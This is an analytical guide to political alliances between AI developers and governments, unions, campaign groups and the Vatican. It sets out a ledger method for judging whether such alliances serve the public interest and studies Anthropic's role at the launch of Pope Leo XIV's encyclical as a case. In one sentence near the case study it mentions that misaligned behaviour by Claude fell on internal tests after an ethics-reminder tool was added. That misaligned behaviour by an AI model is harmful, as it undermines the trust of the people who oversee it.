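# Political alliances of AI developers and how to judge whether they serve the public interest

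## What the alliances are and why both sides want them

A political alliance between an AI developer and a public partner is a lasting arrangement, formal or informal, in which each side gives the other something of value. The developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Public partners can be governments, armed forces, candidates for office, churches, trade unions or campaign groups. The developer usually gains legitimacy and a say in the rules, while the public partner gains technology, money, expertise or credit for doing something about AI.

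Legitimacy is the general belief that an organisation's conduct and power are proper and acceptable. An organisation can have it without being liked. Many people resent the tax office but still accept that it may collect taxes. Influence is any effect on somebody else's decisions, whether or not anyone intends it. Officials who do all their work on one company's software will probably hesitate to ban it, even if the company never asks them for anything. The public interest is harder to define, but a workable start is the benefit of everyone a decision affects, including people who had no part in negotiating the alliance. This definition does not settle whose benefit counts for more when interests conflict, so an assessor also needs explicit criteria.

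In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that states and AI firms can strengthen as well as weaken each other, which much writing on states and technology companies misses by treating the relation as a fight that one side wins at the other's expense. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI firm to influence, constrain or enable the other, and they sort dealings between the two into four types, according to which side acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. A state strengthens a company with subsidies or priority access to chips and weakens it with antitrust suits or export controls. A company strengthens a state by supplying military tools and weakens it by threatening to move abroad to escape a rule. In an alliance, each side expects to come out stronger. The framework covers only these two parties, so it cannot settle whether the public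 also gains.

### The main kinds

Governments often put their agreements with developers into a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no legal duties. One example is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 21 July 2025. It ends with a statement that it is voluntary and not legally binding. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, describes memoranda between states as political commitments without legal rights or obligations. That description also fits memoranda with companies, and the main consequence of breaking one is embarrassment. Some states use the same name for binding instruments, as the Council of Europe points out in material on drafting such texts, so the wording is a better guide than the title. A non-binding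 text uses "will" where a treaty uses "shall", and "commitments" where a treaty uses "obligations". In the British memorandum, most of the concrete items follow the words "may include" or "may also".

Defence contracts are binding, and the government pays developers under them. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

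Large sums in US elections often go through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces them to a January 2010 Supreme Court ruling that permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and to a related lawsuit. Super PACs may not give money directly to candidates or parties. They also may not take money from federal contractors, according to a glossary by the election regulator, the Federal Election Commission. A company with a Pentagon contract may not donate to a super PAC, but its executives may donate their own money. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched by AI investors and executives in August 2025, supports candidates who oppose strict AI regulation.

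Churches, unions and campaign groups have smaller budgets than a defence ministry and mostly contribute their standing. On 25 May 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI (Hale, 2026, in the newsletter post *NYT*). On 8 July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large US union, announced a $23 million partnership with technology companies to train teachers in AI (Chalkbeat, *National AI training hub for educators to open*, 2025). Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024.

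Some alliances are industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to develop safety practices and share what they learn with governments. Such bodies mainly connect companies with one another, but they belong in this list because they let governments deal with several developers through a single organization.

### What a developer gets out of it

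Lawmakers and regulators decide what a company must test, disclose and pay for, and a company whose staff already work with a ministry is likely to hear of draft rules early. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised the suspicion that regulators who come to depend on OpenAI's tools will be more inclined to favour OpenAI. This is an inference about motive. The same article noted that the memorandum left ministers free to take a deal from Anthropic instead, and the memorandum's text keeps future procurement decisions open. An assessor can later check the suspicion against the regulators' decisions.

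Government contracts are the plainest motive. *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025) described a week of industry events in Washington in June 2025. Anthropic had just announced models for national security customers, Meta was offering its Llama models to defence partners, and OpenAI had a model running on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos. Seven years earlier, thousands of Google employees had protested against a Pentagon AI project and forced the company out of it. Goldman also reported that the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy nonprofit, thinks developers want subsidies and steady public contracts to take the risk out of their investments.

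Developers also need electricity, water and land, which they often cannot get without official consent. Public authorities decide on permits and tax breaks, and in many countries they own the grid. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity demand will more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours. The AI Now Institute argues that US states and towns stand to lose billions of dollars in tax revenue through the incentives that companies demand before they build, and that the companies have little proof of lasting local benefit. It also points to the Netherlands and Chile, where local activism led to pauses in construction. Allies in state government give a company a better chance of overcoming local reluctance, which increases when residents face higher costs. In a Politico poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward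 From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill.

The last motive is public trust, which is scarce, at least in the United States. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares this result with four other surveys that used different wordings and finds more negative than positive responses in all of them. In Pew's data, the ratio of concerned to excited adults has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% would require developers to meet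 independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

A company in that position gains little by vouching for itself, but the support of a more trusted ally, such as a pope or a teachers' union, may help. None of these polls measured whether an alliance changes anyone's mind, so how well this works is a guess. An alliance may even hurt the ally. In Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on surveys and discussions with more than 16,000 people. They worried more about AI tools made by private companies than about those made by public bodies or academics. Parker warned that deeper partnerships may strengthen the impression that government is handing power to private firms.

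### What the public partner gets out of it

The best case for alliances begins with access. The most capable models are mostly closed, so outsiders cannot inspect how they work or how the company trained them. Singh and Reuel note that OpenAI declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4 or the hardware behind it. To learn what such a model can do before its release, a government needs either a law that compels disclosure or the company's cooperation, and cooperation is quicker. The memorandum between DSIT and OpenAI provides for a possible programme of technical information sharing with the UK AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. Without such access, officials would probably struggle to regulate the models well. Companies can also gain expertise from their allies. According to El Espectador's *Dios e IA* (2026), priests and theologians contributed to the ethical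 rules for Anthropic's model Claude.

Money and free technology also matter, and the public partner often seeks them out. Fortune (2025) reported that Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, first met Microsoft's Brad Smith in 2023 to discuss a partnership and later approached OpenAI, so that training sessions could use any company's tools. Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. Taking money from three rivals makes the union less dependent on any one of them, though it still depends on the industry. The British government was attracted by investment on a larger scale, including OpenAI's possible participation in its AI Growth Zones, areas it has marked out for data centres.

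Finally, officials want credit for acting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in the summer of 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog that either party could reap "real potential rewards" if it convinced the public that it had the right approach. Neither has done so yet, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Passing a law takes years and makes enemies, whereas ministers can publicly sign a memorandum in an afternoon. They can therefore get credit long before the memorandum produces any results, even if it never does.

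### Why the alliances are hard to judge

One act can serve both interests. The AFT and its backers plan to train 400,000 teachers over five years. If they succeed, the teachers will have had free training that their schools might never have paid for, and the companies will have introduced their products to a large part of the profession. Singh and Reuel's table of mechanisms lists a company that advocates for oversight as strengthening the state, and a company that lobbies for global rules that weaken state control as undermining it. From the outside, both look like company staff meeting officials about a draft. Singh and Reuel concede that they cannot tell whether companies undermine states on purpose. Motive is therefore a poor test, and an assessor learns more by asking what changed and for whom.

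Much of the evidence is also not public. Tech Policy Press called the published details of OpenAI's partnership with Britain sparse, and Parker asked the government for a clear account of where companies influence the adoption of their own technology. Super PACs must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the original source of the money is not always disclosed, because one organisation can pass it to another. Security work and commercial terms can be legitimate reasons to withhold details, so a missing document does not prove that a deal is bad, but it does limit how favourable a judgement can reasonably be.

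The results of an alliance also come late. The AFT's target is set for around 2030. OpenAI (2025) announced its British agreement as a partnership "to deliver AI-driven growth", but the memorandum contains no sum of money and no deadline, so nobody can say when it will have failed. Journalists and legislators usually have to judge an alliance on the day it is signed, when the main evidence is an announcement that the two parties wrote themselves.

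### The order of an assessment

The sequence matters because it is easy to start from a view of the company and collect reasons afterwards. An assessor should proceed like this:

1. Write down what each side gives and gets, with the evidence for every entry and a blank where there is none.
2. Choose the criteria for the public interest before seeing how the case scores on them, and apply the same ones to every company and government.
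3. Look for influence on the rules: what the company asked for, what the officials decided, and whether they would have decided it anyway.
4. Trace the money, through election committees and through partners who receive payment.
5. If a government or an armed force is involved, read the agreement itself for duties, limits on use and the cost of leaving.
6. Test any safety promise against the record of voluntary pledges in other industries, and ask what happens to a company that breaks it.
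7. Give a verdict, state how confident it is, and name the evidence that would change it.

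## Mapping what each side gives and gets

An assessment starts with an exchange ledger, a table of what each side of an alliance gives and gets, with evidence for each entry. The ledger records what was exchanged and when, and leaves out motives because they are a poor test of whether an alliance serves the public interest.

### Why treat an alliance as an exchange

The idea of mapping what each side gives and gets comes from research on lobbying. Amy Hillman and Michael Hitt's *Corporate Political Strategy Formulation* (1999) starts from the observation that policymakers need things companies can supply. A company can offer information by sending lobbyists, commissioning research or testifying as an expert. It can offer money through donations, speaking fees or paid travel. Or it can build a constituency by winning over voters, employees, customers or other people the policymaker cares about,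 so that the pressure comes from them rather than from the company.

Hillman and Hitt also distinguish companies that engage in politics one issue at a time from companies that maintain political relationships even when no particular issue is at stake. Political alliances are ongoing relationships of this kind, which makes it hard to match what each side gives with what it gets. A favour in March may be in return for one from the previous autumn, and often no document connects them.

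Pieter Bouwen argues in *Corporate lobbying in the European Union* (2002) that each EU institution gives access more readily to lobbyists who can supply the kind of information it lacks. Bouwen calls this information "access goods". The European Commission drafts technical laws, so it mostly wants expert knowledge, which large firms have plenty of. The European Parliament wants to know what a whole sector needs across Europe, which European trade associations can tell it. The Council, where national ministers sit, wants the same information about individual countries, which national associations are best placed to supply.

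If Bouwen is right, AI developers are likely to get the best access to public bodies that know little about their models and cannot learn about them elsewhere, which is true of many public bodies. But Bouwen warns that access is not the same as influence, since a company can get every meeting it asks for and still not get the decision it wants.

Neither theory was made for a partner like a church, which passes no laws and mainly contributes its reputation. Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) is more useful here because it distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people support it because they benefit from it. It has moral legitimacy when people think it is doing the right thing, whether or not they benefit, and they may judge this by its results, procedures or leaders. It has cognitive legitimacy when it makes sense to people so readily,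 or seems so inevitable, that they no longer imagine doing without it.

A teachers' union can give a company some pragmatic legitimacy among teachers who get free training. A pope can offer mostly moral legitimacy. Cognitive legitimacy probably comes from long use. If every ministry drafted its letters with the same two chatbots for ten years, few ministers would still think of using them as a choice. Suchman considers moral legitimacy harder to manipulate for selfish ends than pragmatic legitimacy, which gives a company another reason to seek a trusted ally.

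Exchange theory can make everything look like a bargain, even when people are acting on their beliefs. A ledger can list what a belief led somebody to do, but it can't show whether the belief was sincere. It also leaves out everyone who is not a party to the exchange, so an assessor should add a row for outsiders who gain or lose. How much their gains and losses count depends on the criteria for the public interest.

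### How to fill it in

A map of an alliance starts with the parties, divided more finely than in the press release. "The government" may be one ministry that wants investment and another that is responsible for regulating the investor. The map also lists each party's other dealings with the company and its rivals, such as contracts, lawsuits, donations and past jobs. For example, it matters whether a company offering a free licence is also waiting for a ruling from the recipient.

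The next step is to list what passes each way, with one item per row. Items need to be specific, such as "six weeks of access to an unreleased model" rather than "partnership." Promises and deliveries need separate rows, so the $23 million that technology companies pledged to the American Federation of Teachers goes in one row and the money the union has received so far goes in another.

The map should date each item by when it happened, not by when a newspaper reported it. An act cannot have influenced a decision already made, so one date can be enough to rule out a theory.

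Next comes the quality of the evidence. Four grades are enough for most cases:

- **Document:** a text or recording that anyone can check.
- **Named witness:** somebody who was there and says so publicly.
- **Press report:** a journalist's account that relies on people the reader cannot question.
- **Inference:** a conclusion that somebody has drawn from other entries.

A retelling never gets a better grade than the original, and it often deserves a worse one.

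Secret items and unknown items need different marks. If the parties signed a nondisclosure agreement, the assessor knows that they chose to hide something. If nobody has asked about an item, a blank means only that the research is incomplete.

The last step is to ask whether each party could leave the alliance today and what it would lose by leaving. The party that would lose less usually has the stronger bargaining position. Among public partners, a bishop who attends a seminar might lose almost nothing, while an army that has built its planning software around one model might lose a great deal.

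### Tracing something that has no price

Unlike money, legitimacy leaves no bank records, but most of the acts that transfer it are public, so the ledger can list those acts instead.

Anyone assessing an invitation needs to find out who proposed it and whom else the host considered, because an invitation the company sought is weaker evidence of esteem than one the host thought of. For a shared platform, they need to compare the event with the host's normal practice, since any extra honour lies in the difference. For an endorsement, they need to record the exact words and what those words endorse, because praise for a person's willingness to turn up is easily repeated later as approval of the company or even its product.

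Finally, an assessor can check how the company later uses the alliance by searching its website, advertisements, investor filings, court papers and testimony for the partner's name, and comparing mentions from before and after the alliance began. If the name turns up in a sales pitch or a hearing, the company is using what it gained from the alliance. Other people may use it too. Five days after Olah's appearance at the Vatican, Wagman (2026) drew on the combined authority of Silicon Valley and the Holy See, opening an opinion piece by observing that the two agreed and suggesting that they might know something governments did not.

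### Anthropic and the Vatican: the parties

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical (a long letter of papal teaching) with AI as its central subject. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research into what happens inside AI models, spoke at the launch. On 29 September, Elizabeth Dias of The New York Times reported what had happened around the event. Her report, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), draws on interviews with Olah and with 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had taken part in the company's outreach.

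The Vatican had been talking to AI companies for a decade by then. Church officials and technology leaders began a series of private conversations in Rome, the Minerva Dialogues, in about 2016, according to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026). Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn took part. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had private audiences with Pope Francis. Anthropic, founded in 2021, became involved with the Vatican later than these rivals. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) describes executives seeking advice from leaders of various faiths.

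As far as the public evidence shows, Anthropic's own outreach to Catholics began with an email in October 2025. A colleague introduced Olah, an atheist, to Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, because Olah was "looking for Catholic voices". Camosy contacted Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, who visited the company in December with Brendan McGuire, a priest. Longer meetings followed and soon included other religions. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), published six days before the launch, counted more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

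The dates of these meetings are unclear. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports a gathering of around 15 religious thinkers in late March, while Religion News Service reports that Green attended a meeting with around 15 Christian leaders in April. These may be two meetings or one. The April dinner that opens Dias's report included an Orthodox rabbi, Mois Navon, so it may have been part of another meeting.

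The religious side also includes more than one party. The Holy See issues the teaching, and a loose group of scholars speak for themselves. A few people have ties to both. Bishop Paul Tighe is secretary of the Vatican's department for culture and education. Anthropic lists Tighe, Green and McGuire as outside commenters on Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company's model should behave. McGuire co-founded an institute that Santa Clara's ethics centre runs together with Tighe's department. Green has also advised the company, supported it in court and explained it to reporters. None of this is improper, and Religion News Service told its readers about it. But a journalist who needs an independent expert on the alliance should probably ask someone else.

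In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What is Anthropic?* notes that Green and several other Catholic scholars filed a brief backing the company in the resulting court case. Camosy led that effort in March, and the brief argued that the Church's moral vision supported Anthropic's position. The company had also given $20 million to a political group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. It posted Olah's speech on its website beside announcements of a $65 billion funding round, at a valuation of $965 billion, and of a confidential draft filing with the US securities regulator.

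By the time of the launch, Anthropic was in a dispute with its own government, had a stake in the debate over regulation and needed to reassure investors. Appearing with a pope who wanted AI regulated was therefore helpful to the company.

### The launch and the dispute over paragraph 99

The Vatican usually presents an encyclical in its press room, where a few officials and guests take questions. This time, PBS News reported, it held a formal event in its main auditorium, where two leading cardinals presented, the pope gave a speech and Olah was among the lay speakers. The difference is a fair indication of how much the event honoured Olah, though he shared that honour with two theologians, Anna Rowlands and Leocadie Lushombo.

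Vatican officials chose to approach Anthropic because it appeared to put ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny initially asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined, and Olah went instead.

Days before the event, Olah read an advance copy. Paragraph 99 denies that AI systems undergo experiences, feel joy or pain, or have a moral conscience. Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* quotes the Times as reporting that Olah was "so alarmed" by this position that he proposed pulling Anthropic out. According to Hale, two participants told the Times that after the delegation reached Rome, Olah and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously.

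Olah did speak. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), again citing the Times, reports that he chose to support the event despite the disagreement and felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. He also voiced them publicly in his speech, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026). He told the hall that Anthropic's researchers had found states inside the models that work in some ways like joy, fear or grief. He said he did not know what this meant and asked the Church for "ongoing discernment". The blogger Zvi, in *RTMH*, reads the speech as an endorsement of the document that also disagrees with its central point, which seems right.

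Most of the speech was about other things. Olah said that every leading AI lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for outside critics who would tell the labs when they were failing. He also said there was no mechanism for sharing the gains from AI with the world's poor, and he wanted the Church's help with this. Even a text this public needs checking, because the published copies differ. In the Vatican's copy of the speech by Olah (2026), he asks for people "who care about things going well", and Anthropic's copy adds "and insist on safety".

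Anthropic has said little in reply. It declined to comment to Religion News Service before the launch. When the Times asked about the Vatican conversations, the company would not discuss the details, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic一直在积极游说梵蒂冈考虑人工智能意识* (2026), a retelling on a Chinese news site. Errors in the retelling show why an assessor should go back to the original. It turns Olah's alarm into fury and his proposal to withdraw into a threat. It also describes the US defence secretary as keeping the meetings with scholars secret, presumably because "NDA" was mistranslated.

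Those nondisclosure agreements exist, but their scope is less clear. Dias writes that many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research, which is ordinary practice for a technology company. She also writes that the company demanded confidentiality for key aspects of many conversations. This broader demand is hard to reconcile with an encyclical that, according to panellist Rowlands (2026), calls for decisions about technology to move out of private boardrooms.

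The company's public account was also incomplete. Dias found that the meetings were meant both to gather moral wisdom for training Claude and to raise the possibility that AI is conscious. Anthropic's announcement of 19 May describes only the moral advice, although Camosy told Religion News Service that same week that participants had discussed whether Claude has "moral status".

### The ledger

| When | Who gave what to whom | Evidence |
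|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Scholars gave Anthropic advice, including comments on Claude's constitution | Document and named witnesses (Religion News Service) |
| Same months | Anthropic gave scholars access to its programmers and unpublished research, plus dinners and small gifts | Named witnesses and press report (Religion News Service, The Salt Lake Tribune, Hale) |
| Same months | Scholars promised Anthropic confidentiality | Press report (The Salt Lake Tribune); terms secret |
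| March 2026 | Catholic scholars gave Anthropic a supporting court brief | Document (Religion News Service) |
| May 2026 | The Vatican gave Anthropic an invitation and an advance copy | Invitation public; advance copy from a press report (Hale) |
| 25 May 2026 | The Vatican gave Olah a place on the platform, and the pope thanked him by name | Public event (Hale) |
| 25 May 2026 | Olah gave the encyclical public support and admitted that labs have conflicting incentives | Document (Olah) |
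| Late May 2026 | Anthropic gave papal advisers its arguments about AI consciousness | Press report, two participants (Hale); content secret |
| Any date | Money between Anthropic and the Vatican | Blank |
| After May 2026 | Changes in Church teaching because of Anthropic | Blank |
| After May 2026 | Changes in Anthropic's conduct because of the encyclical | Blank |

Either side could have withdrawn before the launch, but doing so would have brought some bad headlines. It would have looked odd for Anthropic to back out on the pope, and the Vatican had already announced its guest. Since then, leaving has probably been easy for both, because no public evidence suggests that the Vatican depends on the company's money or software. The scholars can stop attending whenever they like, but their promises of confidentiality may still apply after the meetings end.

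### Borrowed standing, or a hearing for the Church?

People disagreed about the alliance before it had produced anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported criticism that the Vatican was tacitly endorsing a technology giant, and others talked of "pope washing", in which a company associates with a religious leader so that people overlook its conduct elsewhere. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, welcomed Anthropic's interest in ethics but said the unease about its presence was valid. A Vatican official told National Catholic Reporter that the invitation was unusual and should be taken as a sign of how seriously Leo wanted to engage the world. Rowlands, who shared the panel with Olah, reports both views without taking a side.

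The timing supports the suspicion that Anthropic borrowed standing from the pope. The company got a place beside him during a court fight and a funding round, and it published the speech under the heading of its own outreach programme. Whatever anyone intended, the company almost certainly gained some moral legitimacy that day.

But this explanation is a poor account of what Anthropic wanted. The Vatican did the asking, and the chief executive turned it down, which would be an unlikely choice for someone seeking the pope's blessing. Olah's proposal to withdraw fits even less well, because a company that only wanted the photograph would not have cared much about paragraph 99. The proposal may have risked little, since it was private and came to nothing, or the threat to withdraw could have been a way to gain leverage over the Vatican. The simpler explanation is that Olah cares about the question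 of AI consciousness, and the months of meetings with scholars support it.

The Church arguably got a good deal. The encyclical contains the passage Olah disliked, and according to National Catholic Reporter it also calls for government regulation of AI companies and criticises the concentration of digital power. The Church got a leading developer to be present for these criticisms and to agree publicly that labs need outside critics. Camosy had predicted that Olah's presence would give the document "a kind of credibility" in Silicon Valley. Three months later, McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, found that it was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers.

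It is unclear how much of that support is due to Olah. A pope's first encyclical gets attention anyway, and The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that the dramatic unveiling partly overshadowed the document. Companies may also listen without changing their behaviour. Green recalled working with Google and other companies on ethics materials around 2018, and said these efforts did not always seem to make a difference. Anthropic can point to one concrete result of its consultations, though it came from scholars' advice and not from the encyclical. After a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, its researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, but the company has not yet worked out how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

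The favourable account therefore holds up better for the Vatican. The Vatican lent its platform for a morning, published what it wanted and kept its freedom to criticise. 凤凰网 reported that on 2 October Leo condemned machine-made art for lacking the human spark, which does not suggest that he feels indebted to the industry.

The scholars are in a weaker position. They gave Anthropic advice, a court brief and the use of their names, and agreed to confidentiality, in return for access and hospitality. They are also the group whose opinions Anthropic demonstrably changed. Many told Dias that they had arrived sceptical about AI consciousness, and many of those left ready to take it seriously, including at least a few converts. They may have been persuaded by good evidence, but outsiders cannot examine it. Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, tells newspaper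 readers that many people at the AI labs share the Church's vision of humanity. This may well be an informed opinion from somebody who has met them, but readers have to take it on trust.

### What the unchanged text shows

Hale concludes from paragraph 99 that "Leo did not move", and takes this as proof that no company edits Catholic doctrine. Hale may be right, but the paragraph is weaker evidence than it looks.

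No outsider has compared the advance copy with the published text, but the passage remained in a form Olah still disagreed with. If Anthropic asked for the passage to be removed, the Vatican refused. But Anthropic may only have asked the pope's advisers to keep an open mind in future, in which case there was no requested change for the Vatican to refuse.

The dates favour the second possibility. Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May. Olah read it days before the launch on the 25th, and the lobbying took place after his delegation had arrived in Rome. By then the text had probably been final for a week or more, and a sensible lobbyist would have been trying to influence the next document. The passage is also what one would have expected without any contact. An earlier Vatican text on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), had already tied intelligence in its fullest sense to conscience, responsibility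 and soul, as Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* explains. Failing to change a settled position in a few days is therefore only weak evidence that the lobbyists lacked influence.

Paragraph 99 also doesn't rule out influence on the other paragraphs. Gizmodo cited a Washington Post finding that the encyclical mirrors specific language Anthropic uses to explain how AI works, and reported that Leo described Olah as having worked with the Vatican for some time. The encyclical calls AI systems more "cultivated" than "built", and Olah told the audience that they are "grown". But this image is common in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want development of the most powerful AI to stop, used it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shared wording would be stronger evidence of influence if only Anthropic used it, or if it first appeared in a draft written after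 a meeting with the company. Even then, the Vatican might only have asked an expert how the technology works and written down a correct answer.

Dated drafts or an account from one of the advisers Olah's team approached would settle most of this. Without either, the best place to look is the Vatican's next text on AI. If it treated machine consciousness as an open question and one of those advisers had worked on the text, that would be much better evidence of influence than anything in the encyclical.

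## Choosing criteria for the public interest

The ledger for Anthropic and the Vatican records who gave what to whom, but not whether anyone else is better off. An assessor needs to set the criteria for judging that in advance, because almost any alliance does well against criteria its supporters choose afterwards.

The working definition of the public interest, the benefit of everyone a decision affects, does not settle hard cases, such as whether a small saving for most taxpayers makes up for a dry well in one village. Philosophers have given three main answers to questions like this, and an assessor needs different evidence to apply each one.

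### Three accounts of the public interest

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, thought that a community is nothing more than its members, so its interest is the sum of theirs. On this account, an alliance serves the public interest if the gains to everyone it affects exceed the losses. To judge this, an evaluator would collect opinion surveys, figures on how many people use a service, and estimates of costs and savings.

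Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, objects that this account confuses the public interest with the interest of the majority. If a deal saves 9,000 residents a little tax and ruins 500, it passes a head count. A true sum of benefits and harms would include how badly the 500 suffer. But nobody can measure ruin and tax savings on the same scale, so in practice people tend to count heads or money.

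Voting has a problem of its own, which Boot illustrates with three voters and three options. Suppose three councillors can sign a data centre deal, renegotiate it or refuse it:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Sign | Renegotiate | Refuse |
| Michael | Renegotiate | Refuse | Sign |
| Molly | Refuse | Sign | Renegotiate |

Mary and Molly prefer signing to renegotiating, Mary and Michael prefer renegotiating to refusing, and Michael and Molly prefer refusing to signing. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings of three or more options has this kind of problem if it meets a few modest fairness conditions.

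Adding up preferences also means taking them as given, which Pieraccini counts as a shortcoming in *The public interest in environmental law*. Preferences often change. In the Politico poll, support for a local data centre fell once the question mentioned higher energy bills.

On the procedural account, the public interest is whatever comes out of a fair process. In some versions, that process is a contest between interest groups. Others require people to give reasons their opponents could accept, in the hope that this will change what they ask for. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing AI projects, quotes the political scientist Barry Bozeman's view that fair procedures and open minds bring people closer to an ideal they partly discover along the way. Evidence of whether a process was fair includes invitation lists, submissions, minutes, tender records and the reasons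 officials gave for their decision.

Boot finds this account circular too. Its defenders tell participants to aim at the public interest, but also define the public interest as whatever the participants agree on. Even a fair process can produce a bad deal, especially when one participant built the technology and the others have only read about it.

The third account starts from a list of rights and common goods. Aristotle's version, in which the good of each citizen coincides with the good of the state, strikes most modern readers as paternalistic because it implies that anyone who disagrees is mistaken about their own good. The philosopher Brian Barry offered a more modest version based on people's roles. The same person may oppose a lower speed limit as a driver but welcome it as a parent. Everyone is also a member of the public, and the public interest consists of the interests people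 share in that role. A factory owner may profit from dirty air but still has an interest in clean air as a member of the public.

*The Public Interest* (Boot, 2024) defines something as being in the public interest if it increases people's opportunities to pursue the permissible ends they share as equal members of the public. Building on Barry, Boot argues that people in this role share an interest in the conditions that let each of them pursue their own plans, such as the rule of law, basic rights and political accountability. The evidence for whether something meets this definition is mostly legal, including the powers that courts and regulators keep, along with assessments of effects on rights and the environment.

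This "civic" account has gaps too. Privacy and security are both on the list, and they often conflict. The list is also too general to show whether training teachers to use chatbots is a good use of their time, which depends on the results.

An assessor can use all three accounts, since judging most alliances requires evidence of results, process and rights. When the accounts conflict, the civic account should probably set the limits. Courts, regulators and voters can still correct a deal that wastes money or excludes residents, but a deal that weakens their power to do so makes other harms harder to correct too.

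### Is the term too vague to test?

In December 1948 a journalist asked President Harry Truman whether he was also against lobbyists who worked for his own programme. Truman replied that "we probably wouldn't call those people lobbyists" and described them as citizens appearing in the public interest. *Where it all starts* (Bitonti, 2020) uses the story to show how easily people attach the phrase "public interest" to whatever they already support. Some scholars have called the concept empty, and Marx and Engels thought the powerful used such language to pass off their own interests as everyone's.

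Critics of the term "public interest" have a point, because a minister who declares a partnership "in the public interest" hasn't explained whom it benefits or how. But lawyers use the term regularly. Boot (2024) notes its role in European data protection law, whistleblower protection, American broadcasting standards and the rules on taking private property. Boot also reports that when the law leaves the term undefined, judges apply it case by case and nobody can predict the result.

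The best answer to the objection is Barry's observation that "interest" is a comparative term. Nobody can say whether a policy is in someone's interest without comparing it with at least one other policy. The question "Is this alliance in the public interest?" is therefore incomplete until the assessor names an alternative. The assessor could ask whether the alliance is better than no deal, the same deal after an open tender, or a law that compels the company to do what it is now offering to do. Evidence can answer these questions, or at least make one answer more likely.

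Failure to serve the public interest is often easier to recognise than success. Bozeman's *Public-Value Failure* lists signs that public values are losing out even where a market is efficient, including benefit hoarding, a scarcity of providers, and a short time horizon. For example, if one company's customers get all the gains from a publicly funded computing centre, people can see that something has gone wrong without a complete theory of the public interest.

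Some vagueness remains. Two careful people can agree on every fact about an alliance and still disagree about how much privacy to give up for a faster benefits office, though they will at least know that this is what they disagree about.

### Rules that already exist

Several public bodies have written rules for dealing with powerful companies. The broadest are in the *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The recommendation, revised in May 2024, is addressed mainly to governments. It defines lobbying to include attempts to sway the media or the wider public, and public decisions to include contracts, grants and licences as well as laws. The recommendation would therefore cover a developer's advertising campaign for a publicly funded data centre.

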